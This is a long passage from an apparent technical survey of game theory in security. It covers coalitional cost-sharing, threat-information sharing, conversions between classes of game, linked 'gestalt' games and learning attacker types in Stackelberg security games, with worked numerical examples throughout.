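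The Shapley value still gives each firm 24. But A and B could leave and take 30 each. C could then offer A 35 and keep 25, and so on. The firms would gain most in total by staying together, but however they divide the gains, some pair could do better by leaving.

A subsidy of 18 for the full group would make an equal division stable, and so would a high enough cost of leaving. The ε-core allows each group to get up to ε less than it could secure on its own, and *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (2015) interprets ε as the overhead of breaking away. Here an equal division is stable if leaving costs a pair at least 12, perhaps in legal fees.

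### Pooling alerts, data and insurance

Collins and colleagues give cooperating intrusion detection systems as one use of coalitional games, since combining results from several systems can identify an attack with more confidence than using one alone. In the alarm game with harmless visitors, a detector that flags 90% of attackers and 5% of harmless visitors was useless on its own when one visitor in a hundred was an attacker. If two companies with the same visitors each have such a detector, and the detectors make independent errors, a visitor whom both flag has a 77% chance of being an attacker, above the 20% at which an alarm becomes worthwhile. By comparing flags, each company raises its payoff from −0.05 to −0.02 per visitor.

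Iman Vakilinia and Shamik Sengupta proposed a coalitional game for sharing threat information. According to Iqbal and colleagues, organisations in this game divide the profit through participation fees and the Shapley value. If the pooled data saved each of the three firms in the first example 30, C would pay A a fee of 10 to reach the Shapley division.

Such a contract is hard to enforce. It can oblige C to pay, but only C knows what it has found, so C can hold back its best data and the others couldn't prove a breach. The numbers are also hard to obtain. Collins and colleagues complain that models of sharing treat information as an abstract quantity without units, and firms can't negotiate over a gain of 60 if nobody can measure it.

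Vakilinia and Sengupta also proposed a coalitional form of cyber-insurance for organisations that use a common platform. These organisations are difficult to insure together because one flaw in the platform could hit them all at once. Suppose three firms each have a 10% chance of losing 100 in a year. Alone, each needs a reserve of 100 to be sure of covering a breach. If breaches are independent, a joint reserve of 200 falls short only one year in a thousand. But if a flaw would hit all three at once, they need a joint reserve of 300, the same total they would need separately.

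### Sharing the cost of protection

The most detailed results concern firms that can pass malware or contaminated goods to their partners. In *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, 2022), each firm either protects itself and guards its links to unprotected partners, or accepts an expected penalty. The firms divide the costs, and a division is in the core if no group of firms pays more than it would on its own.

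Suppose A supplies B and C. Protecting any firm costs 10, and a customer pays 5 to guard its link to an unprotected supplier. A firm that isn't secure expects to lose 6 if it is A and 20 if it is B or C. Acting alone, A accepts its expected loss of 6 while B and C pay 15 each, for a total of 36. Together, they protect A and no longer need to guard the links, so the total falls to 30. Under the Shapley value, A pays about 3.67 and each customer about 13.17, so each firm bears a lower expected cost than it would alone.

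Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan prove that the game is always convex if firms know only their own costs, so stable divisions exist, including the Shapley value. But no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the Shapley value in every such game unless P = NP. Charging each firm what it adds as firms join in a fixed order is fast and stable, but unfair. If the order is A, B, C, the charges are 6, 14 and 10, although B and C are identical.

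Their alternative, the "agreeable allocation", averages only over orders in which the firms already willing to protect themselves join first, followed by those for which protection becomes worthwhile once the earlier ones have joined. It is stable, easy to compute, and needs payments only between direct partners. It treats customers B and C equally, but charges them 15 each, as much as they paid alone. Supplier A pays nothing and so gets the entire saving.

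The agreeable allocation doesn't always exist. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan simulated costs for 50 networks of real alliances in food manufacturing and found one in 56.7% of runs. They report that payments between direct partners could achieve the Shapley value in only 0.79%. That figure includes only cases where every firm would protect itself even without cooperation, so it may be too low. In the supplier example, for example, direct payments can achieve the Shapley division even though A wouldn't protect itself without cooperation.

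### What if outsiders matter?

The proof that a stable division exists relies on each group making the pessimistic assumption that every firm outside it is unprotected. If C can see that A is protected, C has no reason to guard the link. C's cost outside the group is then 10 if A and B keep cooperating and 15 if they don't, but a characteristic function can assign only one cost to C on its own.

A partition function can represent both. It gives each group's worth for every way the other players might group themselves. In the example, A and B would still protect A after C left, since this costs them 20 together instead of 21. C would therefore pay only 10 by leaving, and so would B. A can always go without protection and pay 6. Each firm will stay only if it pays no more than it would by leaving. These amounts add up to 26, but the total bill is 30, so at least one firm would pay less by leaving.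 Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan prove that the full group can be unstable when costs and actions are public, and they give this kind of free-riding as one of the reasons.

The modeller must also decide what a firm expects the others to do when it leaves. A cautious option is the α-core, in which a group leaves only if it would be better off whatever the others did. If C left, it might have to pay 15, so the Shapley division is stable again. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (2023) warns that the α-core is one of the most permissive versions of the core and sometimes allows economically implausible outcomes. In this example, C stays because it fears that A and B would abandon a deal that saves them money.

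A partition function accounts for other defenders but not for the attacker, whose response can turn a gain from cooperation into a loss. Suppose one visitor in ten is an attacker in the earlier example of two companies with detectors. With separate detectors, each company's equilibrium payoff is −0.15, and attackers attack 30% of the time. If attackers kept attacking at that rate, comparing flags would raise the payoff to −0.11. But the companies would then stop raising the alarm when only one detector flags a visitor. An attacker would trigger an alarm 81% of the time, just below the 5/6 (about 83%) needed for deterrence, so attackers would always attack and each company's payoff would fall to −0.18.

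Companies that can commit to an alarm policy avoid this problem. They can deter attackers by raising the alarm for about one in eight of the visitors whom only one detector flags. Comparing flags then improves each company's payoff from about −0.13 to −0.10. A modeller should therefore solve the game against the attacker for each possible coalition before filling in the characteristic function.

### Wireless devices that can't pay one another

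Firms can compensate one another with money, but some gains can't be transferred. *Distributed Coalition Formation Games for Secure Wireless Transmission* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2009) studies devices that want to keep eavesdroppers from overhearing them. A device's payoff is its secrecy rate, roughly the rate at which it can send data to its destination minus the rate at which the best-placed eavesdropper can receive that data. Devices can combine their signals so that they cancel out at the eavesdroppers, but this takes at least K + 1 devices for K eavesdroppers. The devices must first exchange their data, and this exchange uses power and can be overheard.

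One device can't transfer part of its secrecy rate to another, so v(S) has to list what each member gets, not a total. The overhead of exchanging data usually keeps the full group from forming, so the core is of little use. Saad and colleagues instead let groups merge if at least one device gains and none loses, and split under the same condition. This process always reaches a point where no further merger or split is possible.

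In simulations with two eavesdroppers and 45 devices, cooperation raised the average secrecy rate by up to 25.3%. Groups averaged about two devices, and the largest had about six. With eight eavesdroppers, the advantage nearly disappeared. These results assume that the devices know the quality of the channel to each eavesdropper, which is optimistic because an eavesdropper who only listens reveals little about itself. Saad and colleagues describe their analysis as an upper bound for cases where the eavesdroppers' locations are unknown.

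The rule for splitting a coalition also assumes that agreements are binding. A device that would do better alone must stay if leaving would hurt a partner, but a phone's owner can switch the phone off.

### Attackers who join forces

Attackers can form coalitions too. Suppose the defender in the alarm game commits to raising the alarm nine times in ten. A lone attacker expects −0.4 from attacking, so it waits. Now suppose two attackers strike different machines at once and the defender can stop only one intrusion. If there is an alarm, one attacker loses 1 and the other gains 5. If there isn't, both gain 5. Together they expect 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6, and they would still get 4 if the defender always raised the alarm.

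Neither attacker would gain by attacking alone, so waiting is an equilibrium between them, but they would gain by attacking together. Collins and colleagues point to stricter solution concepts, such as the k-resilient equilibrium, in which no group of up to k players can gain by deviating together. They object that these concepts assume any set of players can collude, which may not be true of attackers.

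Since no alarm rate deters the pair, the defender would do better to keep them apart. Sinha and colleagues list "coalitional security games", which have this aim, among the emerging uses of Stackelberg models, and give breaking up terrorist cells as a motivating case. If there were three attackers, an empty core would help the defender because they could never settle how to divide the proceeds, though two of them might still attack without the third.

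The Shapley value can also help an agency decide whom to watch when it can't watch everyone. *Cooperative game theoretic centrality analysis of terrorist networks* (Lindelauf, Hamers and Husslage, 2013) proposes this use and applies it to rank the people behind Jemaah Islamiyah's Bali bombing and al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. Here the value measures each person's importance rather than dividing a payoff.

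*Ranking Terrorists in Networks* (Husslage, Borm and colleagues, 2014) refined the method. Each person has a weight for skills or money, and each link has a strength. A connected group of two or more is worth the sum of its members' weights times the strength of its strongest link. A disconnected group is worth as much as its most valuable connected part. In the paper's five-person example, the person with the largest weight ranks only fourth because they have a single contact. That contact ranks third despite having a small weight.

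For the 19 hijackers of 2001, the method ranks Mohamed Atta first, followed by Ziad Jarrah and Marwan al-Shehhi. Husslage and colleagues then added or removed up to four links, or changed four people's weights, 1,000 times each. The top five usually changed far less than they would have in a random ranking. That is an easy test to pass, and a robust ranking can still be wrong. The weights also came from the official report on the attacks, so an agency watching the network beforehand would have had much less information.

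Larger networks are harder to rank because the number of possible groups doubles with each extra person. The exact algorithm in *Computational Analysis of Connectivity Games* takes time proportional to the number of connected groups, which helps when most people have few contacts. Hamers, Lindelauf and Husslage still found size a problem when they studied the network behind the 2015 Paris and 2016 Brussels attacks in *Analysing ISIS Zerkani Network using the Shapley Value*.

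## Converting one class into another and combining classes

A modeller can often rewrite a game from one class as a game from another and solve it with the second class's methods. But the new game may be much larger or leave out part of the original.

### From Bayesian to normal form

The Harsanyi transformation turns a Bayesian game into one without private types. Chance picks the types in an opening move, and each player chooses a plan for what to do as each type. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) notes that the new game has the same Nash equilibria as the original.

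In one version of the alarm game, one attacker in four is a spy who gains 20 from a breach, and the rest are thieves who gain 5. The attacker now has four plans, and each payoff is an average over the two types.

| | Both attack | Only the thief attacks | Only the spy attacks | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | −1, −1 | −1, −0.75 | −1, −0.25 | −1, 0 |
| **No alarm** | −5, 8.75 | −3.75, 3.75 | −1.25, 5 | 0, 0 |

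The defender still has two rows, but each extra type doubles the number of columns, so 20 types produce 1,048,576 columns. Most of this table is redundant, because each type chooses independently and a plan is a best response only if each type's choice is best for that type. DOBSS, the algorithm behind the Los Angeles airport schedules, therefore uses one small table per type, and Paruchuri and colleagues prove that it finds the same optimum as the full conversion. *Bilinear Games* (2011) gives a similarly compact form for two-player games in which both sides have types.

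The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) points out that the conversion requires a common prior, since players with different priors would disagree about the probabilities of the opening move. A table of complete plans also doesn't show the order of moves, so in a game with several steps, its Nash equilibria can include threats that a player would never carry out. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is meant to exclude such threats.

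### From repeated to stochastic

A repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state. Shapley's equation then reduces to v = val[g] + δv, so v = val[g]/(1 − δ). In the zero-sum alarm game, one round is worth −1 to the defender. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, repeating the game forever is worth −10, and the defender can play each round as if it were the only one.

Outside zero-sum games, the one-state version can lose equilibria. Suppose two firms each get 3 a round if both share threat information and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Within a round, withholding is better whatever the other firm does. With one state, Markov strategies can't depend on the past, so both firms withhold in every round.

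Firms can do better if they remember earlier rounds. Each could share until the other withholds once, and then never share again. Sharing is worth 3/(1 − δ) and withholding 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so both firms keep sharing if δ is at least 1/2. To represent this in a stochastic game with Markov strategies, the modeller has to add a second state, entered once either firm withholds. Huang and Zhu's model of advanced persistent threats also uses the state to summarise both sides' earlier actions.

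### From stochastic to differential

A stochastic game approaches a differential game as its time steps get shorter. For example, a game might have one machine that is either healthy or compromised, with the same numbers as in the differential game with compromised machines: attack and repair rates of up to 0.4 a day, a cost of 0.1 per unit of effort, a loss of 1 a day while the machine is compromised, and a discount rate of 0.2.

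If the players act every h days, the chance of a successful attack or repair in one step is 0.4h at full effort, and the discount factor is 1 − 0.2h. Both players see the state, so the attacker attacks only a healthy machine and the defender repairs only a compromised one. Shapley's equation gives these total losses for the defender:

| Time between actions | Starting healthy | Starting compromised |
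|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.86 | 3.14 |
| 0.1 days | 1.95 | 3.05 |
| Limit | 1.96 | 3.04 |

Sorin (2016), in *Limit value of dynamic zero-sum games with vanishing stage duration*, proved that the values converge in this way for zero-sum games with finitely many states. If r is the discount rate, the equation in the limit is

r v(s) = val [ g(s, i, j) + Σ q(s′ | s, i, j) v(s′) ],

where g is now a payoff per unit of time and q(s′ | s, i, j) is the rate of moving from s to s′. For s itself, q is minus the total rate of leaving.

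Sorin's proof replaces the random state with the probability of each state. These probabilities change smoothly, so they can serve as the state of a differential game. In the example, the new state is the probability x that the machine is compromised, and the defender's loss is 1.96 + 1.08x, close to the x + 2 found for the differential game.

The conversion works only if the chance of a change shrinks with the time step. In the earlier scanning example, an unopposed attack always succeeds within one round. If rounds lasted a second, the attacker would need only one unguarded second. The modeller would therefore have to replace the certain success with a success rate before converting the game.

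Sorin also covers games in which neither player sees the state but both remember all past moves. *Zero-Sum State-Blind Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (2024) proves a later convergence result for games with an unseen state. Neither work covers the usual situation in security, where the attacker knows which machines are compromised and the defender doesn't.

### From commitment to an infinite tree

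A game tree shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point. If a leader commits to a single action, the tree starts with one branch per action. If the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, the tree starts with one branch for every possible set of probabilities over those actions. In the alarm game, the defender first picks any alarm rate from 0 to 1, and the attacker then attacks or waits.

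The standard solution for such a tree is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the tree that is itself a game. In the alarm game, this is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, because the defender has a best rate only if the attacker waits when the rate is exactly 5/6.

Conitzer asks whether Stackelberg mixed strategies then deserve separate study. The case against runs as follows:

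1. Theorists shouldn't add a solution concept if applying an existing one to a different game gives the same answer.
2. Commitment to a mixed strategy changes who moves when and what they know, which a tree can represent.
3. The subgame perfect equilibrium of that tree gives the Stackelberg mixed strategy.
4. So Stackelberg mixed strategies need no theory of their own.

Conitzer accepts the second and third steps and sees some merit in the conclusion. He thinks most game theorists would say that when a player commits to a single action, the players are playing a different game. He also thinks the tree may be the easiest way to justify a Stackelberg strategy from what the players know and believe. But he argues that the disadvantages of using only the tree are too great.

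One drawback is that a computer can't store an infinite tree. Rounding the defender's probabilities to whole percentages makes the tree finite, but with ten actions it still starts with more than four trillion branches, the number of ways to divide 100 units among ten sites in a Colonel Blotto game. Rounding also makes the answer approximate. In the alarm game, the lowest whole percentage that deters the attacker is 84%, which gives the defender −0.84 instead of −0.833. Linear programming finds the exact answer from the original table.

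The tree also makes a connection with the minimax theorem hard to see. In a zero-sum game, the best mixed strategy to commit to is the one with the best worst case. Stackelberg mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium are therefore two different ways to extend minimax strategies to other games. Someone who looks only at trees would see Nash equilibrium as the only extension.

Game trees also make comparisons awkward. The result that commitment doesn't hurt the leader compares two solutions of the same game, but in terms of trees it compares solutions of two different games. Trees also make the close link between commitment and correlated equilibrium hard to see. Conitzer adds that theorists commonly treat correlated equilibrium as a separate concept, even though it is just the Nash equilibrium of a game with added private signals.

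The computational argument matters most in practice, but it doesn't refute the first premise, because a defender of parsimony could call the linear programs a fast method for solving one family of trees. Conitzer concludes that both views are useful, and this is right for security. The table is better for calculating a patrol schedule, while the tree makes it easier to change what the attacker sees, for example by adding an attacker who never looks.

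### Games that set each other's terms

A gestalt game joins several games so that the outcome of one affects another. Collins and colleagues describe it as a chain of games, solved by solving each one. *Flip the Cloud*, by Jeffrey Pawlick, Sadegh Farhang and Quanyan Zhu, defined the gestalt equilibrium for a model with two games. The chain description is too imprecise for this model because each game depends on the other.

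One model combines FlipIt with a signalling game. An attacker and a defender play FlipIt for control of a cloud service that sends steering commands to a driverless car. In the signalling game, the car receives a command without knowing who sent it, and either obeys or relies on its own controls. It compares each command with the steering angle it would have chosen itself and treats a large difference as high-risk.

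Let p be the share of time the attacker controls the cloud, which is also the car's prior probability that a command comes from the attacker. Suppose control is worth u₀ a day to the defender and u₁ to the attacker, and their moves cost k₀ and k₁. If the defender's cost is lower relative to the value of control, the FlipIt equilibrium gives

p = k₀u₁ / (2k₁u₀).

But u₀ and u₁ depend on which commands the car obeys, and that depends on p. A gestalt equilibrium is a fixed point, where p leads to values of control that lead back to the same p.

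In an invented example, each move lowers the defender's payoff by 1 and the attacker's by 2. The car should always obey low-risk commands. Obeying a high-risk command gains the car 1 if the command is genuine and loses it 4 if the command is malicious, so the car should obey only if p is below 0.2.

| Commands the car obeys | Value of control (defender, attacker) | Resulting p |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4, 2 | 0.125 |
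| Only low-risk | 3, 1 | 0.083 |

If the car obeys all commands, the defender retakes the cloud every two days, the attacker strikes every eight days, and p is 0.125. At that value of p, the car is right to obey all commands, which is consistent with the starting assumption.

Now suppose high-risk commands become more useful to the attacker, and control of the cloud is worth 4 to both sides when the car obeys them. Then p rises to 0.25, and the car should ignore high-risk commands. Control is then worth less, so p falls to 0.083 and the car should obey them again. p and the car's best response keep alternating if, as *Flip the Cloud* assumes, both sides send high-risk commands whenever the car would trust them.

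An equilibrium exists if the modeller drops that assumption. Both sides can then send only low-risk commands while the car treats any high-risk command as malicious. Since neither side sends a high-risk command, nothing contradicts the car's belief, and p stays at 0.083. Whether an equilibrium exists can therefore depend on how the modeller chooses among the signalling game's equilibria. Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu leave the general conditions for existence to later work.

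Conitzer's question applies here too. In a gestalt equilibrium, neither the attacker nor the defender could gain by changing both how often they move and what they send, so the gestalt equilibrium is also an equilibrium of a larger three-player game. Splitting that game in two is still useful because both parts have known solutions and only three numbers pass between them.

### A chain of games for a staged attack

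*On Multi-Phase and Multi-Stage Game-Theoretic Modeling of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Zhu and Rass, 2018) divides an attack into three phases and gives each its own game. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)* (2017) describes such a chain of games in detail. In the infection phase, the attacker chooses among methods such as phishing, and the defender among countermeasures such as reinstalling machines. The last phase, when the attacker does the damage, has a similar game.

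The attacker moves towards the target one stage at a time, and at each stage either tries to penetrate further or stays to gather information. Let I(n) be the value to the attacker of being n stages from the target. If the defender defends, b is the chance that an attacker who tries to penetrate further breaks through, and h is the chance that an attacker who stays remains hidden. The game is zero-sum, and the table gives the attacker's payoffs.

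| | Penetrate | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Defend** | b I(n − 1) + (1 − b) I(n) | h I(n) − (1 − h) I(n) |
| **Don't defend** | I(n − 1) | I(n) |

*On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)* assumes that the best responses form a cycle, so that both sides mix. There is no cycle if being closer to the target is worth more. For example, if I(n − 1) = 10, I(n) = 4, b = 0.3 and h = 0.8, defending reduces the attacker's payoff from 10 to 5.8 if the attacker tries to penetrate and from 4 to 2.4 if the attacker stays. So the defender should always defend, and the attacker should always try to penetrate.

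The attacker loses nothing from a failed break-in but loses everything if caught staying. This makes hiding riskier than attacking, when the reverse should be true for an advanced persistent threat. Suppose instead that a failed break-in gives the attacker a payoff of −4, the same as being caught while staying, and that defending lowers the defender's payoff by 2, which raises the attacker's by 2 because the game is zero-sum. Both sides would then play mixed strategies, with the defender defending about 73% of the time and the attacker trying to break in only about 5% of the time.

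A chain that runs in one direction doesn't need a new solution concept. The modeller can solve the damage game first, use its value in the stage next to the target and work outwards. Rass and Zhu describe the stages as protective shells around the target, with a zero-sum game for each. This is close to a stochastic game whose state is the attacker's current stage. Huang and Zhu instead use a single Bayesian game, in which beliefs about the opponent carry over from one stage to the next, but a chain makes it easier to give each phase its own actions and kind of game.

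### Teams of language-model agents

Zhu proposes using gestalt games to describe teams of AI agents built on language models. The agents might work in a chain, where one reads system logs, the next compares them with known threats, a third assesses the risk and a fourth drafts a response. In a star arrangement, a central agent gives tasks to specialists. Agents can also work in parallel on different parts of a network, or in a loop where they monitor, analyse, plan and act. Zhu suggests that the agents play cooperative games with one another and Stackelberg games against attackers, with a "meta-equilibrium" covering both.

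This is still a sketch, because Zhu doesn't compute an equilibrium for any of these workflows. Some of the problems he raises may not need game theory. For example, if four agents in a chain each independently make an error 5% of the time, about 19% of cases will contain an error, but this is a reliability problem because the agents all have the same objective. Game theory becomes useful once an attacker can choose which agent to mislead. The loop could also fail to settle, as in the cloud model, so Zhu recommends limiting the number of rounds or stopping once the results change little.

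### Choosing a class

The typical problems in the last column mostly follow the uses that Collins and colleagues found.

| Class | Question it answers | Solution concept | Typical security problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal form | What should each side do without seeing the other's choice? | Nash equilibrium, or minimax strategies if zero-sum | Tuning an intrusion detection system |
| Stackelberg | What should the defender commit to if the attacker will observe it? | Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | Patrols, moving target defence |
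| Bayesian | How should a player act without knowing the opponent's type? | Bayes-Nash equilibrium, or perfect Bayesian equilibrium with several steps | Suspicious users, honeypots |
| Stochastic | What should each side do in each state? | Markov perfect equilibrium, or optimal stationary strategies if zero-sum | Intrusions that spread in steps |
| Differential | How hard should each side push at each moment? | Saddle point if zero-sum, otherwise Nash equilibrium | Malware on many devices |
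| Evolutionary | Which behaviour will spread? | Evolutionarily stable strategy, or long-run averages if there is none | Information sharing among many firms |
| Coalitional | Who will cooperate, and how should they divide the gains? | Core, Shapley value | Pooling alerts or insurance |
| Gestalt | How do linked games affect one another? | Solutions in order for a chain, a fixed point for a loop | Cloud-controlled devices, staged attacks |

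Some problems belong to more than one class. Suppose some of the people planning to attack an airport watch its patrols for weeks and others don't. The game is Bayesian because the police don't know which kind of attacker they face, and it is also Stackelberg for the attackers who watch. In the alarm game, the mixture of attackers makes no difference to the defender, because raising the alarm five times in six is part of an equilibrium whatever share of them watch. As in the games about guarding targets, the mixture matters more if guards have to follow fixed schedules or several attackers strike at once.

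The right class of game can change as a worm spreads. In the earlier example of a worm that spreads twice as fast as the defender repairs machines, an outbreak that starts with one machine has a 50% chance of dying out, but one that starts with ten has a chance of less than 0.1%. So a stochastic game suits the first few infections, and a differential game is reasonable once the worm has spread more widely. The modeller can use the outcome of the first game as the starting point of the second. If the main question is whether thousands of users will install a patch, an evolutionary game is a better choice.

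A Bayesian game with several steps fits a ransomware negotiation better than a coalitional game does. Both sides can gain from a deal, since if a company would lose 100 without its files, any ransom between 0 and 100 leaves both the company and the gang better off. But the agreement isn't binding, because no court will make the gang hand over a working key. The gang also doesn't know what the files are worth, and the company doesn't know whether the gang is reliable. If the gang demands 40, the company should pay only if it thinks the chance of recovering its files is above 40%. A gang with many victims also has a reputation to protect, which the modeller can add as a state. If companies obeyed a law against paying ransoms, the law would add a commitment, and the gang would have to decide as a Stackelberg follower whether to attack at all.

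## What a defender must know to use each class

Security researchers use an equilibrium to tell a defender how to play. Collins and colleagues point out that a defender can't compute most kinds of equilibrium without a complete description of the game. An equilibrium can also serve as a forecast of where play will settle, and in that case the players need to know much less. Each player adjusts according to how well their own actions work, without knowing the opponent's payoffs, and the equilibrium is where they stop adjusting, if they do.

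In the alarm game, the number that matters most is g, the value of a breach to the attacker, and it is also the hardest to measure. If the attacker loses 1 when detected, the best alarm rate to commit to is g/(g + 1). A defender who believes g is 5 therefore raises the alarm five times in six. If g is really 4, the defender raises it slightly too often and loses 0.03. If g is really 6, the attacker always attacks, and the defender gets −1.67 instead of −0.86. The loss from guessing too low in this example is about 24 times the loss from guessing too high.

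### What 80 models take for granted

Collins and colleagues ran two Google Scholar searches for each of their phrases and looked at the top 20 results of each. They limited one search to 2017 to 2022. They used the other to find influential papers of any date, and kept at most the five most cited. The sample therefore favours prominent models and leaves out anything published after 2022.

To compute the solution in any class of game, the defender must know all the players and all the actions open to them. Every class except Bayesian games also requires all the players' payoffs. Stochastic and differential games usually require the current state as well, and Bayesian games require the history of play. No paper stated all of its assumptions about knowledge.

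The assumption that a defender knows the other players and what they can do is more unrealistic for some problems than for others. Firms that share threat information know who their partners are and what they can do. In moving target defence, a commercial scanner can list the attacker's options if the attacker uses only published vulnerabilities. The assumption fails against an advanced persistent threat, because a defender can't know everything a stealthy and resourceful attacker can do. Even the number of attackers may be unclear, since one attacker can control many internet addresses, yet 76% of the models have exactly two players. Collins and colleagues recommend starting from several possible lists of players and letting the defender learn which is right.

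They report that 79% of models use a Nash equilibrium or a variant, but this figure includes Stackelberg and Bayesian solutions, which require the defender to know different things. They also put the share of the five most popular kinds of model (normal form, Bayesian, stochastic, FlipIt and differential) at 74%, but their table gives 64 of 79, or 81%. The higher figure supports their complaint that researchers keep using the same few models.

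More seriously, their list of what a player can know omits the type probabilities in a Bayesian game and the transition probabilities in a stochastic game. Both classes therefore appear to require less knowledge than they do. The table below adds these and other requirements from the games in earlier sections.

| Class | What the defender must know about the others | What else the defender must know |
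|---|---|---|
| Normal form, zero-sum | Their actions | The defender's own losses |
| Normal form, general | Their actions and payoffs | Whether they will play their part of the equilibrium |
| Stackelberg | Their actions and payoffs | Whether they observe the commitment |
| Bayesian | The actions and payoffs of every type | How common each type is |
| Stochastic | Their actions and payoffs in every state | The current state and the transition probabilities |
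| FlipIt | Their move cost and the value they put on control | What they learn during play |
| Differential | Their possible controls and payoffs | How fast the state changes, and the state itself for feedback strategies |
| Evolutionary | The payoff of each strategy | How many use each strategy now, and how they copy |
| Coalitional | What every possible group could gain | Whether agreements are binding |

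When the defender commits to a strategy first, the defender must know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker need not know the defender's. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest that this may be why deployed systems use the Stackelberg model. In a Bayesian game, the defender needs a list of possible sets of attacker payoffs and a prior probability for each, instead of one known set. Korzhyk and colleagues consider the exact methods for solving Bayesian games practical only for small security games, because these methods list every possible assignment of guards.

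Collins and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, cyber defenders hardly use game theory, and they attribute this to defenders lacking the information it requires. They didn't survey defenders, so this is an impression. The explanation also seems incomplete, since airport police and air marshals adopted schedules based on Stackelberg games even though these relied on estimates of what terrorists want.

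### Scores and ranges instead of exact payoffs

Defenders can take the payoffs from data they already have. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each published flaw for how severe it is and how easy it is to exploit, and some Stackelberg models of moving target defence derive both sides' payoffs from these ratings. Collins and colleagues count this among the best features of the models they reviewed, and it is better than inventing numbers. But the scores don't account for attackers' different aims, such as those of a thief and a spy, and they don't cover unpublished flaws. The version of CVSS also matters, as in the honeypot study by Rahman and colleagues.

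A defender who doesn't know the attacker's gain exactly may still be able to set limits on it. Robust methods find the strategy with the best worst case over all payoffs within those limits. If a breach in the alarm game is worth between 4 and 8 to the attacker, the defender should raise the alarm eight times in nine. This deters every attacker in the range and guarantees the defender a payoff of −0.89. With no upper limit, the defender has to raise the alarm every time, for a payoff of −1. If the true gain is 5, that is only 0.17 lower than the payoff the defender could get by knowing the gain exactly.

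Robustness also requires only a small loss in the patrol example with four targets and two guards. The cautious plan from that example lowers the defender's expected payoff by 0.21 and makes target 1 a full unit better for the attacker than any other target. The attacker then still prefers target 1 even if the defender has misjudged the reward for every successful attack by up to 0.75. Leaving target 1 unguarded widens the margin to about 2.4 units, the most that two guards can achieve. A defender whose estimates are too imprecise for that margin has to plan for attacks on the other targets as well.

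### Learning from the attacker's replies

A defender who meets the same attacker repeatedly can find the best commitment by trying different mixed strategies and watching the response, as Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala showed in 2009. In the alarm game, the defender can use binary search. The defender tries an alarm rate of 50% and sees an attack, so the rate that deters the attacker must be higher. The next trials are 75% (attack), 87.5% (no attack), 81.25% (attack) and 84.4% (no attack). The defender settles on 84.4%, close to the ideal 83.3%, without learning what a breach is worth to the attacker.

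The defender loses payoff during the search, because the attacker attacks whenever the rate is too low. The five trials give the defender −8.47 in total, compared with −5 for raising the alarm every time. The better rate then gains 0.16 a round, so the defender recovers the difference after about 22 more rounds. Each round also has to last long enough for the attacker to work out the new rate.

With more actions, the defender has to find the boundaries between regions in which the attacker's best response differs. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* that the 2009 method may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the defender's actions and the precision of the payoffs. Their method removes the exponential growth with precision, and it doesn't need an indifferent attacker to break ties conveniently. The number of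 trials can still grow exponentially unless one side has a fixed number of actions, and an earlier proof shows that no method can avoid this in general.

Guarding targets is easier. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) describes a method whose number of trials grows only polynomially with the number of targets. The method improves the defender's strategy among those that lead the attacker to choose a particular target, and leaves other targets unguarded until one of them is attacked.

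Experimenting to learn the attacker's type can be too risky when an unguarded target is as valuable as a passenger terminal. Blum and colleagues give an example in which the defender shouldn't experiment at all. One guard protects two targets. If the attacked target is unguarded, the defender loses L at target 1 or 1 at target 2. The attacker is equally likely to be of a type that values target 1 twice as highly as target 2 or a type that values them equally. Guarding target 1 three fifths of the time would reveal the type in one round, since the first type would attack target 1 and the second target 2. But if L is 1,000, the defender's expected loss in that round is about 200, and knowing the type would then save only about 8 on average over 100 rounds. The defender should instead guard target 1 two thirds of the time, even though this never reveals the type.

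### Many attackers in an unknown order

Most defenders face a series of different attackers. In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) let an adversary choose each attacker from a list of k known types. They measure a learning method by its regret, the difference between its total payoff and that of the best fixed mixed strategy in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

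The types divide the possible strategies into regions where every type's response stays the same, and the best strategy lies at or near a corner of one of them. The defender can therefore choose among finitely many corners, giving more weight to those that would have done well so far. With n targets, the regret is at most proportional to

- √(T n² k log(nk)) if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack
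- T^(2/3) n k (log(nk))^(1/3) if the defender sees only which target the attacker chose.

In the second case, the defender sets aside a few random rounds in each block of time to estimate how common the types are.

These guarantees are weak at realistic scales. With ten targets, five types, payoffs between −1 and 1, and the unstated constant in each bound assumed to be 1, guaranteeing an average loss below 0.1 a round takes about 200,000 rounds in the first case and nearly 500 million in the second. The methods may learn much faster in practice.

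Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improve the second bound in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*. Regret grows only with √T, even when several attackers strike in the same round, each at a varying number of targets, and the defender sees only the combined result. They prove that this is the best possible rate. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. They have tested the method only in simulations, and the defender must still know the payoffs of every attacker type.

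Learning can fail completely if the defender has no list of possible attacker types. Balcan and colleagues prove this with a game that has three targets and one guard, in which only an attack on target 2 is harmless. The defender divides the guard's time between targets 1 and 3, and each attacker chooses target 2 only if the division falls within a certain range. A coin toss decides which half of the previous attacker's range becomes the next attacker's range, so the defender guesses wrong half the time. The last range lies inside all the earlier ones, so one fixed division would have made every attack harmless. The defender's regret over T attacks is therefore at least T/2, even if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack.

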